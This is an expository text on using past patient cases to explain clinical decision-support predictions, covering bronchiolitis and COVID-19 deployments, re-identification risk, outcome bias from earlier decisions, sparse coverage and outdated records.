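Dónal Doyle and his colleagues built software to advise emergency doctors on whether to admit young children with bronchiolitis, a viral infection, or send them home. According to Doyle's thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, Kern Medical Center in Bakersfield, California, used and evaluated the software during a bronchiolitis season.

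The software compares a child with past patients on nine features, including response to treatment, and predicts whether the child will be admitted. It then displays the past case that best supports the prediction, with a short text comparing the two children. Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, reproduce a sample in which the software recommends admission. Some of its entries are:

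| | New patient | Past case (admitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Chest retractions before treatment | None | Moderate |
| Oxygen saturation before treatment | 99% | 98% |
| Work of breathing after treatment | Same | Improved |

According to the text, the past patient was older and responded better to treatment, which is an a fortiori argument for admitting the new one. But the past patient also arrived with moderate retractions (the skin pulled in around the ribs with each breath), so a sceptic could reply that the earlier child was sicker to begin with.

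The researchers gave clinicians the printout on their next shift so that the software would not affect care. About a dozen clinicians rated the prediction, the past case and the text for 109 children. Two specialists then rated the same printouts using the children's records. The table shows how closely the raters agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

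| | Prediction | Past case | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinicians and first specialist | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Treating clinicians and second specialist | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| The two specialists | 0.56 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The low figures mean that people disagreed about which past cases were useful, not that the cases were useless. The treating clinicians consistently gave the software higher ratings than the specialists did. A developer who asked one specialist to approve the displayed cases would therefore learn little about what other doctors thought of them.

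The earlier paper *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh, 2006) concluded that explanations of this type make the system more useful to practitioners. The test on 109 children can't show whether such explanations also improve decisions, because the clinicians had already made theirs.

### Reports on similar patients at Stanford

Stanford's Clinical Informatics Consult Service gave doctors past cases without a prediction. It was open to Stanford doctors from 2017 to 2019 as a research project, according to Stanford Medicine (2021). A doctor emailed a question about a patient and discussed it with a clinician on the team. The team then searched records stripped of identifying information and wrote a report on similar patients, the treatments they had received and what happened to them. Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*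 reports that the service received 100 requests from 53 users and fulfilled 83.

The reports were meant for questions that medical research had not answered, such as how to treat a kind of patient nobody had studied. "The service doesn't tell physicians what to do," said Harrington, a Stanford professor of medicine, in Stanford Medicine Magazine's *Data dealers*. It also doesn't explain a model, because it makes no prediction. A report can mislead if doctors tended to give one treatment to healthier patients, since that treatment will look better than it is.

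The service does show that some doctors will ask for past cases when they can choose the moment, although the emergency and intensive care clinicians in Toronto, who had little time, did not find this appealing. The service also continued in another form. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Launching eConsult Service for Community Physicians* reports that two of the service's researchers co-founded a company, Atropos Health, in late 2020, and that Stanford later planned to build the company's work into an offering called "Patients Like Mine". Outside medicine, the Dutch police system for classifying web shops uses precedents to reach its answers.

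### A heat map in live use

Ud Din and colleagues describe one study as the only real-time deployment in their review. They report that 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw a model's predictions with heat maps. The original paper, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020), doesn't establish this. The study surveyed physicians at two San Diego hospitals about 202 chest X-rays, but did not compare their diagnoses before and after they saw the heat map.

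In 41 of the 202 responses, the physician said the heat map had contributed to a decision. Twelve of these concerned the treatment plan, 11 concerned tests, and six concerned the final diagnosis. Several physicians said they had ordered COVID-19 tests because of the heat map, and that some came back positive. The survey was voluntary and relied on physicians' own accounts, so it doesn't show that the software improved care.

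The study is only indirectly relevant to past cases. No physician saw one, and the heat map showed the prediction itself, colouring each pixel by the model's estimated probability of pneumonia. The survey is still a warning that physicians can find a tool easy to use without it affecting their decisions. They agreed that the display was easy to use in 178 responses, more than four times as many as said it had affected a decision. A past case takes longer to read than a heat map, so a hospital can't assume that emergency doctors would use past cases even if they liked them.

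A hospital that explains predictions with past cases also has to keep real patients' records suitable for display. The records may identify someone, give a misleading outcome, include too few patients of some types, or be out of date.

### Privacy

Removing a patient's name doesn't always hide who they are. Among 10,000 cases stored by a hospital, for example, age and medical history might be enough to identify a 31-year-old whose heart failed after childbirth.

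| What the display reveals | Patients who match |
|---|---|
| A woman in her thirties | 400 |
| A woman in her thirties with heart failure | 8 |
| A woman in her thirties whose heart failed after childbirth | 1 |

A nurse who knows a stored patient could recognise her from the displayed facts and learn the rest of her record. The hospital can reduce this risk by counting how many stored patients match those facts and removing detail until at least ten do. But a viewer may know a fact the count leaves out, such as the month she was admitted. And if all ten matching patients were readmitted, anyone who knows she is among them learns that she was readmitted. The hospital should also ask staff who did not design the display to try to identify patients from it. If they identify anyone, the display is unsafe. Even if they can't, someone who knows more might be able to.

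Protecting her has a cost, because childbirth may be exactly what makes her a good match for the next patient. The alternatives to showing her real record all lose something:

| Alternative | What the doctor loses |
|---|---|
| Remove details | Facts that may make the case relevant |
| Alter details | Assurance that a patient like this existed |
| Generate an artificial patient | A real outcome |
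| Summarize a group | The history of any one person |

An altered record may get a different prediction from the model, so the software has to run the model on it again. Generating a patient record doesn't guarantee privacy, because the generator may reproduce someone from its training data almost exactly. Measuring the distance from each generated record to the nearest real one can catch such copies.

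In *federated learning*, several hospitals train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of patient records. This raises a related problem, because the best match for a patient in one hospital may be in another. If each hospital shows only its own patients, no record has to move, but a small hospital may have no close match. If the hospitals share learned prototypes instead, the doctor sees a pattern rather than an actual patient, and a prototype built from only one or two people may still reveal them. The software could also send the new patient's embedding to the other hospitals and get back only a count, such as seven readmissions among nine similar patients. The doctor then can't inspect those nine cases, and the embedding may reveal something about her patient.

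### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

A child welfare agency can confirm neglect only in families it investigates. Suppose it receives 200 reports, and neglect is equally common in families with and without welfare benefits, but screeners investigate families on benefits far more often.

| | Families on benefits | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 100 |
| Families where neglect is present | 20 | 20 |
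| Investigated | 80 | 20 |
| Neglect confirmed | 16 | 4 |

If the agency stores all other reports as "no neglect", neglect will seem four times as common in families on benefits. Screeners who see past cases from these records will then be inclined to investigate such families even more.

Storing "not investigated" as a separate outcome helps. Among investigated families, the rate is 20% in both groups, which is correct only because the example assumes that screeners chose at random within each group. Real screeners investigate the reports that worry them most. To check what they miss, the agency would have to follow up a random sample of the reports they set aside. If it followed up 40 of the 80 other families whom nobody investigated, it should find about eight cases of neglect where its records show none. This works only if the follow-up can detect neglect. An investigation is a serious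 intrusion on a family, but a gentler follow-up, such as checking for later hospital visits, would miss many cases.

Hospital records have the same weakness. The bronchiolitis software predicts admission, which is a doctor's decision, not a fact about the child's illness. Walsh and colleagues note that Kern Medical Center sent more children home than a second hospital did, and that more of those discharges failed. They add that the decision also depends on bed availability, the distance to the family's home and the parents' reliability, none of which were in the software's data. A past case marked "sent home" is therefore weak evidence that sending the child home was right.

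A hospital can check recorded decisions by asking a second doctor to review the records without seeing the first doctor's decision. At Kern, the reviewer made the same decision for 93 of 109 children, which leaves 16 whose recorded decision is open to question. *Comparing the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Thompson and Doyle, 2008) gives some evidence that this kind of review identifies the doubtful cases. When the reviewer and the treating clinician agreed about admission, their ratings of the software's prediction agreed 88% of the time, against 71% expected by chance. When they disagreed about admission, their ratings agreed 62% of the time, no better than chance. Some of that drop was inevitable, because people who disagree about admitting a child will usually disagree about advice to admit them.

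Successful treatment can also distort the records. If a nurse's visit keeps a high-risk patient well, the case base stores her as "not readmitted", and the next doctor may conclude that a similar patient doesn't need a visit. Showing the visit along with the outcome would warn the doctor, who still wouldn't know what would have happened without the visit.

### Patients with few similar cases

In Koh and Liang's altered readmission data, only four children under ten remained, and three of them had been readmitted. If software showed a doctor a new child's ten nearest neighbours from these data, at least six would be older patients. If it showed only the four children, the doctor would see a readmission rate of 75%, compared with 12.5% among the 24 children in the original data.

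A hospital can look for such gaps by measuring the distance from each stored patient to their nearest neighbours and comparing the results between groups. Long distances for children would show that their neighbours are poor matches. The hospital can also test how often the neighbours' majority outcome is correct for each group, but this is not very informative for very small groups. Among the four children, a majority vote of the other three would be right for three of them, but four cases are too few for that result to mean much.

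The best evidence for this kind of check comes from the prostate cancer test by Crabbé and colleagues, in which the residual helped to tell British patients from American ones. This supports using the residual to find unfamiliar patients, but it doesn't show that doctors who get a warning would give the prediction less weight.

Privacy rules can make coverage worse. If the hospital displays only details that at least ten patients share, it can't show that the four children are under ten. The software could display a notice that the case base has too few similar patients to show, which is more useful to the doctor than substituting adults without a notice.

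### Old cases

When COVID-19 reached San Diego, a display of past chest X-rays could have shown other kinds of pneumonia but no earlier cases of the new disease. Carlile and colleagues deployed a model with the same limitation. Its developers had trained it on 25,684 older X-rays because no public collection with labelled signs of COVID-19 existed yet.

Less dramatic changes are harder to notice. Suppose a hospital begins nurse visits for heart failure patients, and their readmission rate falls from 30% to 15%. Cases from before the change will make new patients look twice as likely to be readmitted as they are. Policy can also change what a record means. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a mental health programme whose model draws on jail bookings, ambulance calls and case files, and they suggest counting bookings over the last six months, 12 months and five years. If the county stops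 jailing people for minor offences, two bookings in six months may reflect more serious offences now than they did five years ago. Software that matched people on these counts would still treat a current client and a past client with two bookings each as alike.

To check whether its records have aged, an institution can predict each year's outcomes using only cases from earlier years and see whether the errors grow. Dividing the records at random would mix patients from before and after the nurse visits began, which would hide the change. But testing in order of time may not reveal a problem quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%, the hospital would need about 120 patients from before the change and 120 from after it, which could take years for a rare disease.

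Old cases may include the only patients from a small group, so it isn't always best to delete them. A hospital can keep them and display their dates to show the doctor which ones came before a new treatment. The year is usually enough for this, and an exact date could help someone identify the patient.
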